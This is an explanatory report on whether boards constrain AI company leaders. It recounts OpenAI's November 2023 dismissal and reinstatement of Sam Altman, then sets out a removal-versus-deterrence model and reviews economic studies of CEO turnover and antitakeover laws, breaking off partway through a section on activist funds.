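# Removal or deterrence: how to judge whether a board constrains an AI company's leaders

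## What happened to OpenAI's board in November 2023?

A board of directors has final legal responsibility for an organisation. It approves the largest decisions and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive, who runs the organisation day to day. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. Some AI developers instead gave control to directors who answer to a public mission, hoping they would restrain the company's leaders when commercial pressure conflicted with safety. Much of that restraint depends on the power to dismiss the chief executive, which OpenAI's board used in November 2023.

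On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that develops the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive and one of its founders. Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that he would return, and three of the four directors gave up their seats.

### Who controlled the company

Altman, Elon Musk and several other backers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, a type of organisation that has no owners and must spend its income on its stated purpose rather than distribute it as profit. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all humanity. Research on large models soon needed more computing power than the founders' donations would buy. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a commercial subsidiary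 that could raise capital from investors and offer staff something like shares. It capped both groups' returns, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

From then on the original charity, OpenAI, Inc., was a nonprofit parent, meaning a nonprofit that controls a commercial company. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the nonprofit wholly owned a management company, which governed the commercial subsidiary. Investors could buy a stake in the business without gaining any say over the people at the top. Fortune (2023), which had reviewed a chart of the structure from late 2022, reported that the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, and that no director could have a financial interest in OpenAI.

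Microsoft was the extreme case. It first invested $1 billion in 2019, and by Fan and Nguyen's count its investment eventually reached $13.75 billion, much of it as cloud computing. A backer that large would normally ask for a board seat and get one. According to BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, OpenAI's directors did not need to offer one because their duty was to the mission rather than to profit.

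In October 2025, OpenAI made its commercial arm a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding certificate, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation still controls the company. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. Fan and Nguyen point out that the law assigns no particular weight to the public benefit and leaves the balancing to the directors. Before this change, the directors of 2023 had a simpler instruction, which was to put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

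### The power to remove

Investors had no vote, so only the directors could dismiss a director. The rules are in the January 2016 bylaws, which OpenAI filed with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The directors in office were also the only "members", a nonprofit's closest equivalent to voting shareholders. The members elected the directors every year, so in effect the board elected itself. A majority of members could remove any director at any time, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, and did not need to hold a meeting or give notice.

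Dismissing the chief executive was a separate step from removing him as a director. The bylaws let the board remove any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's employment contract, but the procedure was stricter than for removing a director. The board had to either meet, with at least forty-eight hours' notice to each director, or act in writing with every director's agreement. A majority that wanted to surprise a chief executive who also sat on the board could therefore first remove him, and anyone likely to side with him, as directors, and then dismiss him as an officer by the unanimous written consent of the remaining directors.

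OpenAI may have changed these rules before 2023. The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but the board had nine in early 2023, so OpenAI had probably amended at least that clause. In the week after the crisis, The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* still relied on the 2016 bylaws to describe the majority's power to add and remove directors, and the events were consistent with those bylaws.

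Three of the nine directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left during 2023, and nobody replaced them. That left three executives and three outsiders. The executives were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority took four votes, so the outsiders needed an executive's vote to act against Altman, and in November Sutskever joined them.

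### The five days

On Friday 17 November the four directors told Altman by video call that he was dismissed, minutes before they made it public. OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, and that the board no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said that they expected a seamless transition. Brockman was to step down as chairman and stay on as an employee. The announcement listed only the other four as board members, so he had lost his seat too. He resigned from the company that day.

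Hardly anyone outside the board knew in advance that it would remove Altman. An investor told Fortune that OpenAI's investors had heard nothing beforehand. Microsoft, which OpenAI depended on for computing power and money, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The secrecy gave Altman no time to organise against the vote. It also meant that staff, investors and Microsoft were unprepared for a change of leader, and that the directors entered the weekend with an interim chief executive who soon wanted Altman back.

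By Saturday the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, was discussing Altman's return. On Sunday he and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Murati returned to her old post.

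The move that did most to change the directors' position came on Monday 20 November, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group, run as an independent unit. The same day, most of OpenAI's employees signed an open letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and Brockman and then resigned themselves. They wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and that Microsoft had assured employees of jobs for everyone who wanted to move. That assurance made the threat credible, because employees who left could keep working with the same colleagues under the same leaders.

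Counts of the signatures differ. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 of 700 employees, Fortune (2023) gave more than 700 of roughly 750 that day, and later accounts often give 745 of 770. The differences probably reflect signatures arriving through the day and different estimates of staff size. All three put the share between 93 and 97 per cent. A signature on such a letter is weaker evidence of willingness to leave than a resignation, and some employees may have signed because everyone around them had. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But the directors had little time to find out how many would actually leave.

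Sutskever was among the signatories. Early on Monday he had written publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and he was now demanding the resignation of a board on which he sat. His change of side badly damaged the directors' standing, but the three outsiders still held three of the four votes, and no one else could remove them. They could legally have kept Shear in office and let the staff leave. Their formal authority, meaning their legal right to decide under the bylaws, had not changed since Friday, but using it could have left them in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

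According to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023), OpenAI announced late on Tuesday 21 November that it had reached "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. Microsoft had no vote during these days, but Fortune (2023) said in December that Nadella had played a key role, along with other investors, in forcing the directors to reverse their decision.

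### The terms of return, and the quarrel over reasons

Altman's supporters did not get everything they had asked for. The staff had demanded that the whole board resign and had proposed two new independent directors, Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Under the agreement, Taylor became chairman and Hurd did not return. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the second of the three seats. D'Angelo kept the third, and was the only director who stayed of the four who had voted for the dismissal. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events and his own conduct.

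The new arrangement took effect formally on 29 November. Altman and Taylor's messages to staff that day, published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, confirmed the three directors and Murati's return as chief technology officer. Sutskever left the board, as Toner and McCauley had agreed to do. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reinstates Altman as CEO with changes to the governing board* (2023) reported that Microsoft, which had no representative on the nonprofit's board before the crisis, would have a non-voting observer there.

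In this report, "the reversal" means Altman's return within five days and the replacement of most of the directors who had dismissed him. The reversal was large, but the old directors secured some terms in exchange for leaving. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his seat on the board until March 2024, and the investigation went ahead.

The people involved have never agreed on why the board dismissed Altman. The directors said publicly that he had not been candid with the board, and Toner later gave examples of information that she said he had withheld. Altman said he was "super confused" by the decision. Many outside observers thought the cause was a dispute about safety. The Economist called the reasons murky and suggested that the board may have seen too much pursuit of new products and too little concern for the risks. Fortune, citing The New York Times, reported that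 Sutskever had worried about how fast Altman was bringing technology to market. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for the new board, reported in 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the old directors, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not driven their decision. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

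There is little dispute that OpenAI's old board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale accepted this even though it worked for the directors who replaced that board. The four directors used that right, but the dismissal lasted less than a week. Did their power to remove him constrain Altman or OpenAI's other leaders in the years before they used it, and does the same power constrain its leaders now?

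## What is the difference between judging a board by removal and judging it by deterrence?

There are two ways to judge whether a board constrains its company's leaders. A board passes the removal test if it can dismiss a leader in a crisis and make the dismissal last. It passes the deterrence test if the possibility that it will act changes how leaders behave from day to day. OpenAI's old board failed the removal test in November 2023, when Altman returned within five days of being fired. His return is much weaker evidence about deterrence, which depends on what Altman and the other executives did, or decided not to do, in the years before the firing, when the board could have dismissed them.

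Judging a board by deterrence requires comparing what leaders do with what they would do if the board had no power over them. The board's power binds them only if the two differ. A speed limit of 120 does not bind a driver who would never exceed 90 anyway. A chief executive who tells his directors everything may fear for his job, or he may be someone who would be as open with any board. The board's power binds him only if fear is part of the reason for his openness.

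Judging a board by either criterion means looking beyond its bylaws. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and explains the gap between them by who has information. In its model, a superior, such as a board, and a subordinate, such as a management team, each try to find out which projects are worth doing. If the board finds out, it picks the project it prefers. If only the managers find out, the board accepts their proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. Suppose a board with all of the formal authority informs itself about one decision in five, and the managers inform themselves about four in five. The managers then get their way 64 per cent of the time and the board 20 per cent, and in the remaining 16 per cent neither knows enough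 to start a project.

OpenAI's directors lost real authority in another way in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave. Aghion and Tirole mention that possibility only briefly, in a variant where subordinates may quit if a superior's decision hurts them badly enough.

### Four invented boards

A board can pass one criterion and fail the other. Each cell of this table holds an invented example.

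| | A dismissal would last | A dismissal would collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **The prospect of dismissal changes conduct** | A hospital's directors have a deputy ready to take over. The chief executive reports every serious error within a day, because she expects to lose her job if she hides one. | A founder's staff would force his return within a week. He dreads the scandal of a public dismissal all the same, so he clears risky products with the directors before launch. |
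| **The prospect of dismissal changes nothing** | A charity's directors could replace its head tomorrow and the donors would accept it. But they meet twice a year and read only what he sends them, and he spends as he likes. | A shipping company's directors are old friends of the chief executive, and its lenders would call in their loans if he left. He tells the directors about decisions after he has made them. |

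The founder's directors are weak in a crisis but useful the rest of the time. The charity's directors would easily win a showdown, but they are not useful the rest of the time, and they would first have to know there was a reason for a showdown.

### Why an unused power is ambiguous

None of these four boards has ever dismissed anyone, so an outsider who counted dismissals could not tell the hospital, where the power to dismiss affects every week's reporting, from the shipping company, where it has no effect.

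The economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described deterrence as the use of potential force, mainly with nuclear weapons in mind. He said a theory of deterrence would be a theory of how to leave forces unused skilfully. Someone who makes a promise has to keep it if it works, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. "A successful threat is one that is not carried out", he wrote, and he noted that a successful strike by employees may be one that never takes place. A dismissal therefore suggests that the fear of dismissal was not enough on that occasion, even though, if it lasts, it shows that the board meets the removal criterion. It may also frighten the next chief executive into better conduct.

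A board may be silent for reasons other than the leader's fear of it. The leader may want what the board wants. The directors may be uninformed, or informed but timid. They may also be holding back on purpose. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, which they distinguish from rubber-stamping. They also warn that researchers who measure real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates need to correct for self-censorship, because a subordinate who knows that his favourite project will be rejected does not propose it.

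Reading the bylaws more closely does not solve the problem. In *Accountability and Information in Elections*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) distinguish formal accountability, which is voters' right to keep or replace a politician, from effective accountability, which is the effort this right gets out of her. They prove that the same institutions can support more than one equilibrium, a stable pattern in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and that the politician can work harder in one equilibrium than in another. Two boards with identical powers could differ in the same way if everyone expects the directors to act at one company and nobody does at the other.

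### A model of the leader's choice

The difference between the criteria becomes more exact in a simple model. A leader is considering a breach, such as withholding facts from the board, which would bring him a gain of G. Against that he sets five other quantities:

- d, the chance that the board learns of the breach;
- a, the chance that the board, once it knows, tries to remove him;
- s, the chance that the removal lasts;
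- L, his loss if he goes for good;
- K, his loss if the attempt fails, for instance in reputation or in months of turmoil.

The three chances are his own estimates. The threat deters him when

d × a × (s × L + (1 − s) × K) > G.

The part in brackets is the average loss he would suffer from an attempt to remove him, and d × a is the chance that his breach leads to such an attempt. Theories of military deterrence use a simpler, related formula. In the encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory*, an attacker holds back if the chance that the defender carries out the threat, times the loss this would cause the attacker, exceeds the attacker's chance of success times the benefits. The formula for a board needs the extra terms because directors may never hear of the breach and because their action can be reversed.

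Suppose, for illustration, that G = 2, L = 100, K = 10, d = 0.5, a = 0.1 and s = 0.8. The leader's average loss from an attempt at removal would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82, and the chance that the breach leads to an attempt is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. His expected loss from the breach is therefore 0.05 × 82 = 4.1, which exceeds the gain of 2. The threat deters him even though he thinks it 95 per cent likely that the directors won't try to remove him, because losing the job would be much worse than forgoing the gain.

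The four invented boards fit the same formula. The hospital has the baseline values, and G stays at 2 and L at 100 throughout.

| Board | d | a | s | K | Expected cost of a breach | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Founder's company | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Charity | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| Shipping company | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | No |

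Judging by removal means looking mainly at s, which puts the charity's board first. Judging by deterrence requires the whole product, which puts the founder's directors slightly ahead of the hospital's, even though four out of five attempts by the founder's directors would fail.

In the baseline case, raising s to 1, so that every dismissal lasts, would increase the leader's expected cost only from 4.1 to 5, while doubling either d or a would increase it to 8.2. With the other values unchanged, he goes ahead with the breach if s falls to one third, a to just under 0.05, or d to just under 0.25. The value of s can fall that far because even a failed attempt to dismiss him costs him something. So a board whose dismissals already tend to last would gain more from finding out sooner, or from seeming readier to act, than from making them more likely to last.

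The chances in the formula are the leader's estimates, so the two criteria can also give different verdicts when he misjudges the board. Directors who could not make a dismissal last may still deter a leader who thinks they could, while directors who would act and win do not deter a leader who expects them to give in, and he discovers his mistake only when they dismiss him. A crisis gives the leader and everyone watching an observation in place of their guesses about s, which is one reason the reversal may have changed conduct well beyond OpenAI.

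The model is limited because it assumes a leader who calculates whether to commit a single breach. Real leaders may not think about dismissal until it is close, and then think about little else.

### What makes the threat believable

The chance a, that the directors would act, is the hardest of the three for a leader to judge, because dismissing a successful chief executive usually hurts the organisation too. Schelling uses the word "threat" only when someone says he will do something he would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. If he would be glad to do it, Schelling calls the statement a warning. Directors who have lost all patience with their chief executive can therefore warn him, but directors who value him and only want to keep him honest have to threaten him, and he may reasonably doubt the threat.

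Such a threat can still work when there is doubt about it. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, calls it a paradox of deterrence that the damage to the threatener need not matter much if the other side believes the threat. Threateners usually make a threat believable through commitment, which means giving up in advance the option of backing down. They can stake their reputation on acting, or hand the decision to the people with the strongest resolve. A board whose directors own no shares and answer only to a mission is an example of the second method, because the directors lose no money of their own when the company's value falls. OpenAI's three outside directors were in that position in 2023, so they were not tempted to save their own money, but they were still vulnerable to a threat by the staff to leave.

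Directors must also act together, and Schelling has an example that fits a boardroom fairly well. A man with six bullets in his gun holds up twenty others. They could overpower him, but only if they agree who goes first, and he can stop them from agreeing by threatening to shoot any two who talk. A chief executive often sits on the board, knows the directors and influences who joins, so a majority that wants to act against him has to sound out its own members without his hearing of it. OpenAI's outside directors also needed an executive on their side. Difficulties like these lower a even where the bylaws let a bare majority dismiss the chief executive.

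The baseline model also leaves out the chance that a leader is punished even if he behaves well. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, a note about relations between states, the economist Myerson (2018) points out that a threat deters in proportion to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance of punishment without one. Suppose the leader puts the chance of an attempt to remove him at 5 per cent if he withholds facts and 3 per cent if he does not, because he thinks some directors want him out anyway. Only the two-point difference gives him a reason to be candid. It is worth 0.02 × 82 = 1.64 to him, less than the gain of 2, so he withholds. The board has less influence over him even though it has become a greater threat to him. Myerson concludes that a state needs credible restraint as well as credible resolve, and that the conditions for punishment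 should be as predictable as possible. Applied to a board, this means that leaders should know roughly what would get them removed.

### Conduct and character

A board's power to replace a leader can serve two purposes. The prospect of removal can make him behave better, and the power lets the board get rid of a bad leader and keep a good one. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, first printed in 1999, the political scientist Fearon (2012) calls these purposes sanctioning poor performance and selecting good types. He writes about elections, but his definition of accountability also covers companies. One person is accountable to another if he is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish him for how he does it. Fearon's examples include chief executives and their boards.

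His distinction implies that deterrence matters more when the problem is a leader's choices, and removal matters more when the problem is his character or ability. A modest chance of losing the job may be enough to stop a competent chief executive who is tempted to keep an awkward test result from the board. But threats can't make an incompetent person competent, and they don't deter someone for whom the gain is enormous, perhaps because he believes that his course is right and the directors' course disastrous. In the baseline case, the leader would go ahead with a breach worth more than 5 to him even if his removal were certain to last. Schelling remarks that madmen, like small children, often cannot be controlled by threats, and a board faces the same difficulty with a sane leader whose conviction is strong enough.

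The two purposes can conflict. After a breach, a director who thinks only about the future will keep the leader responsible if he is still the best person available. A leader who foresees this takes the threat of removal less seriously, and the more indispensable he looks, the less seriously he takes it. In the model, his a is small, however angry the directors may be at the time.

Ashworth and colleagues find a less obvious conflict, in which strong incentives can make it harder for voters, or here the board, to learn how good a leader is. Results depend on both a leader's effort and her quality. If effort makes up for quality, strong incentives narrow the gap between good and poor leaders' results, so voters learn less from the results about which kind is in office. They may end up worse off with a harder-working politician whom they cannot judge. Where effort and quality reinforce each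 other, strong incentives widen the gap and the conflict disappears. A chief executive whose directors watch him closely may fit the first case. He could report everything properly for years, and the directors would learn little about what he would do if they stopped watching.

Selection may also work where deterrence fails. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models office-holders who are either good types, who always make an effort, or opportunists, who do so only when it is in their interest. The public sees results, which depend partly on luck, and can replace the office-holder in every period. When incentives are strong enough, even opportunists always make an effort in one equilibrium, but in others opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, even in the long run. When incentives are too weak for constant effort, in every equilibrium each opportunist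 eventually produces results so poor that the public replaces him, and eventually a good type arrives and stays.

This result is encouraging for anyone who puts removal first, and Kartik and colleagues name a board firing a chief executive as one of the situations it could cover. But it depends on assumptions that are doubtful for a company like OpenAI. In the model, an office-holder who loses his post never comes back, so s equals 1 by assumption, and replacing him must cause little loss. The good outcome may also take a great many periods to arrive. A board that oversees a risky technology may not have time to go through several bad chief executives before finding a good one.

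### Approvals, vetoes and questions

Dismissal is the crudest of a board's means of control. Aghion and Tirole compare an arrangement in which a subordinate needs approval before starting with one in which the subordinate may start without it and the superior can step in later, but only by doing a lot of harm. In the second arrangement, the superior tolerates any mistake that does less harm than stopping it would. Dismissing a chief executive is about the most harmful way to step in, so the power to do it offers little protection against moderate errors, however many there are. A rule that the company may not release a product or sign a large contract without the board's consent catches some of these errors with less harm.

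Approval is a weaker check on urgent decisions, because a superior is more likely to approve them after a cursory look. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp them. A veto therefore constrains managers little if directors must decide overnight from papers that the managers wrote.

Asking questions takes even less effort and improves everything else. In the model of the leader's choice, it raises d, the chance that a breach comes to light. It also leaves the chief executive with fewer innocent explanations, because an omission is easier to excuse than a false answer to a direct question.

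Even so, a strong board may hear less from its managers. Aghion and Tirole show that when a superior can overrule a subordinate, he gains from informing her only if their aims are close enough. The more he tells her, the more likely she is to choose for herself. If her choice would give him little of what he wants, he does better to keep quiet and hope that she accepts his. Their model is about overruling, but fear of dismissal gives a leader the same motive. The terms of the deterrence formula are therefore not independent. A board that seems readier to dismiss raises a, but may lower d because its managers learn to be careful about what they write down.

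### An objection to each criterion

Critics can object that the removal criterion judges a board by one drastic event that most boards never face, and ignores the thousands of ordinary decisions in which a company does most of its good and harm. It can also reward boards that find it easy to dismiss people, and such boards may dismiss the wrong ones. Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014) model this risk in *Governance and CEO Turnover*. In their model, weak governance protects poor chief executives from dismissal, but it also shields the board from pressure by biased or uninformed shareholders. If OpenAI's investors had been able to vote in November 2023, they would probably have brought Altman back sooner.

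The argument for judging a board by removal is that its other constraints depend on its power to dismiss. A chief executive who ignores a veto or gives false answers has to face some consequence, and if everyone knows that dismissals don't hold, the only consequence is K, the harm to him from an attempt he survives. Some leaders also can't be deterred by any threat, so the board can only remove them. The criterion requires only that a dismissal hold when the directors have good reason for it, not that a board dismiss often or easily.

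A more basic objection to the deterrence criterion is that no evidence could count against it. If the board never dismisses anyone, a defender can say the threat of dismissal is working, and if it does dismiss someone, that the threat had always worked before and failed once. A company that wanted to look well governed could therefore claim that any board was a powerful deterrent, even one that had never asked a difficult question.

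This is a good reason to be strict about proof, but deterrence does leave evidence. Executives may drop or change proposals before a meeting because they expect trouble there, and some of them say so in messages or later under oath. Their conduct may also change when the chance of dismissal changes and little else does. This evidence is patchy and often comes out years later. Until some of it appears, nobody knows whether a quiet board's power constrains executives, even if the chief executive has a clean record.

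## What do studies of other organisations show about the threat of dismissal?

Economists have used the career records of thousands of chief executives, mostly at listed American companies, to count how often boards remove leaders. In a few cases, they have also compared how leaders behave when the risk of removal rises or falls.

### How rarely boards fire

Boards of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America, fire about 2 per cent of their chief executives a year, according to remarks by the finance professor Lucian Taylor in SmartCompany. He said nobody had a benchmark for judging whether that was a lot or not enough. *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) provides one, using a model of a board that learns about its chief executive's ability over time and can replace him at a cost. The higher the cost, the longer the board keeps a poor chief executive. Taylor worked out how high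 the cost would have to be for the model to produce as few firings as real boards do, and concluded that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million.

He estimates that most of that cost comes from entrenchment, meaning whatever makes a leader harder to dismiss than the organisation's interests would justify, rather than from losses to shareholders. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) reported his average figures per firing as $300 million in direct costs, such as severance pay, and $1 billion in costs that only the directors feel, for instance because they have a personal relationship with the leader. Without entrenchment, shareholder value would be 3 per cent higher, all else equal.

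Shareholders lose when a board keeps a chief executive they would rather replace, but Taylor notes that shareholders may have accepted a friendly board to attract someone talented. Directors' reluctance to dismiss may also be partly reasonable. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, put the cost of switching chief executives at 20 per cent of the median company's annual earnings, and found that earnings drop when companies make the change.

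Neither estimate measures deterrence. Taylor measures how reluctant boards are to act. Reluctance corresponds to a low value of a, the chance that directors who know of a breach will try to remove the leader. A low value of a can still deter a leader who has a lot to lose, as the previous section's figures showed.

### Departures that only look voluntary

Firings are also hard to count, because companies do not have to say why a chief executive left, and both the executive and the board usually want the exit to look voluntary. Researchers therefore classify departures as forced or voluntary using press reports, the timing of the announcement and the chief executive's age. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, instead asked how many departures would not have happened if the company had performed well, regardless of who made the decision.

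The study covers 2,977 American companies between 1993 and 2011, with 2,727 changes of chief executive. The researchers ranked companies by share returns over about three years, compared with the rest of the industry and adjusted for how much the shares usually fluctuate. Some chief executives leave even when results are excellent, because they retire, fall ill or want to do something else. If chief executives at the best-performing tenth of companies leave only for such reasons, their departure rate is the rate to expect at any company without bad results, and bad results explain any departures above it.

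Their estimates make the step easy to follow. In the worst-performing tenth, about 18.7 per cent of chief executives left in a year, against 7.7 per cent in the best-performing tenth. The share who left because of bad results is then

(0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent a year.

The division corrects for people whom bad results would have pushed out in a year when they were leaving anyway. Averaged over all companies, bad results pushed out 4.4 per cent of leaders a year. Total turnover was 11.7 per cent, so bad results caused about 38 per cent of departures. That share is probably too low, since even a leader with results in the top tenth may leave because those results were not better. Jenter and Lewellen therefore also estimated the two kinds of departure together, with performance-related departures falling gradually towards zero as results improve. This raised the estimate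 to 6.4 per cent a year, or 55 per cent of departures.

Most earlier studies classified between 13 and 21 per cent of departures as forced, but more recent counts are somewhat higher. Lyman's 2025 working paper, *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, counts 1,260 of 5,005 departures up to 2019 as forced, or about 25 per cent. The commercial data firm behind exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* scores each departure by how likely it is that the chief executive was forced out, and classes about three in ten departures from 2017 to 2025 as forced.

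| Source | What it counts | Share of chief executives per year | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyman | Exits classified as forced | About 3% | 25% |
| exechange | Exits scored as forced | Not given | About 30% |
| Jenter and Lewellen, cautious method | Exits caused by bad results | 4.4% | 38% |
| Jenter and Lewellen, two processes together | Exits caused by bad results | 6.4% | 55% |

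Much of the gap comes from departures that look like retirements. The yearly rate of supposedly voluntary departures doubled from 6.8 per cent when results were best to 13.7 per cent when they were worst. The usual rules for classifying departures recorded almost no firings among chief executives aged 60 or more, yet departures in this group still rose steeply when results were bad. Jenter and Lewellen report that founders, often thought nearly impossible to remove, also left at a high rate after poor performance. Counting only announced firings therefore underestimates the pressure on leaders.

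But a board doesn't necessarily cause a performance-related departure. The category includes chief executives who give up and excludes those whose boards fire them over a scandal while profits are healthy. Altman's dismissal was closer to the scandal case, because the directors complained about his candour while investors valued OpenAI highly. Jenter and Lewellen's method would have treated his exit as unrelated to performance, and a leader with results like OpenAI's would have had little to fear from the pressure they measure. They conclude that the threat of a performance-driven exit plays an important role in motivating chief executives, but they infer this from departures and did not observe how chief executives behaved.

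Boards can also become more willing to dismiss leaders for misconduct. The firm exechange classed 18.7 per cent of departures as forced in 2017 and 36.8 per cent in 2018, and it attributes the rise partly to a new intolerance of ethical misconduct after the MeToo movement. A firm's scoring of exits is weaker evidence than an academic study, and two years is a short period, but a leader who relied on the 2017 figure would have misjudged the risk of being forced out in 2018.

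### What managers did when takeovers became harder

To learn whether the threat of removal changes leaders' ordinary conduct, a researcher needs the threat to change for some leaders and not others, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. American law in the 1980s seemed to offer this. In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys control of a company against its managers' wishes, and the managers may well lose their jobs. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed "business combination" laws. Once a buyer's shareholding passed a certain level, these laws barred the buyer from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years, unless the board had agreed beforehand. Buyers often financed takeovers by selling the target's assets, so the laws came close to giving management a veto.

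Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used the fact that such a law applies to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories are. They could compare, for example, two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. Both faced the same local economy, but when Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers became safer in their jobs. The full comparison used 224,188 yearly observations of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

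After the laws, production workers' wages rose by about 1 per cent in the protected plants and white-collar wages by about 4 per cent. Managers closed fewer old plants and also opened fewer new ones, so companies stayed roughly the same size. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1 per cent. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers free from pressure seemed to avoid difficult decisions and pay staff more to prevent conflict, rather than expand their companies as older theories had predicted.

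The timing of the wage increases supports the idea that the laws caused them. In the year before a law passed, wages in affected plants were 0.4 per cent higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. They were 0.9 per cent higher in the year it passed, 1.5 per cent a year later and 1.9 per cent after that. If states had passed the laws because wages were already rising at these companies, the increase should have started earlier.

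This looks like good evidence for deterrence, because managers worked differently in years when nobody was trying to remove them. But later researchers have criticised it on several grounds.

One objection is that managers may already have had a strong defence against takeovers before the state laws passed. Since the mid-1980s Delaware's courts have allowed companies to use a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by issuing new rights to every shareholder except the hostile bidder. A board can adopt one whenever it needs to. If so, the state laws added little protection, and the changes in wages and productivity need another explanation. *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018) argues that a law's effect depends on the state's other laws, the company's existing defences and important court decisions. It also argues that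 many easily identifiable companies did not have the laws imposed on them from outside. For example, executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's law. But Karpoff and Wittry reject the view that the laws gave no extra protection, partly because directors who use a poison pill suffer consequences for it.

The standard analysis of state antitakeover laws can mislead because the laws took effect at different times in different states. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, reran the analysis with newer methods designed for this problem and found little evidence that the laws had a material effect on companies. Even with the standard method, differences between affected and unaffected companies often appeared at the wrong time.

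Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, examined the separate problem of dozens of researchers using the same laws to study different outcomes. If a law has no effect and researchers test a hundred unrelated outcomes, about five will look significant by luck. Of 114 outcomes that researchers had tested with business combination laws, 73 passed the usual statistical test, but only 27 or 28 passed after a correction for the repeated use. That is still more than luck would explain, but a reader should not trust any one of the 73 without checking whether it also passed the corrected test.

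*Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, by Giroud and Mueller, found that after the antitakeover laws passed, operating performance dropped in industries with little competition but did not change significantly in competitive ones. Their explanation is that competition already keeps managers from becoming slack, in which case the threat of takeover was not constraining them there. But the finding depends on the disputed assumption that the laws had an effect.

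### Companies that watched others become targets

Hostile takeovers have become less common, and activist hedge funds now exert some of the same pressure on executives. An activist fund buys a stake, often more than 5 per cent, and presses the company to change its policies. Executives at target companies tend to lose pay and are more likely to lose their jobs. *Governance under the Gun* (Gantchev, Gredil and Jotikasthira, 2019) examines what happens at companies that no fund has targeted yet. Its sample of 45,357 company-years includes 905 cases from 1997 to 2011 in which a fund targeted a company.

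They needed to separate fear of activists from everything else that makes an industry's companies change together. They estimated the danger to an industry from the new money flowing into activist funds that already held shares there, because such funds come under pressure to spend it quickly on industries they know. They then used directors' connections to estimate how keenly each company felt the danger. A director who had studied with a board member of a recent target in another industry would have a better idea of how an activist campaign harms the people involved. They compared companies with and without such connections, in industries where the danger rose a lot and in industries where it rose little.

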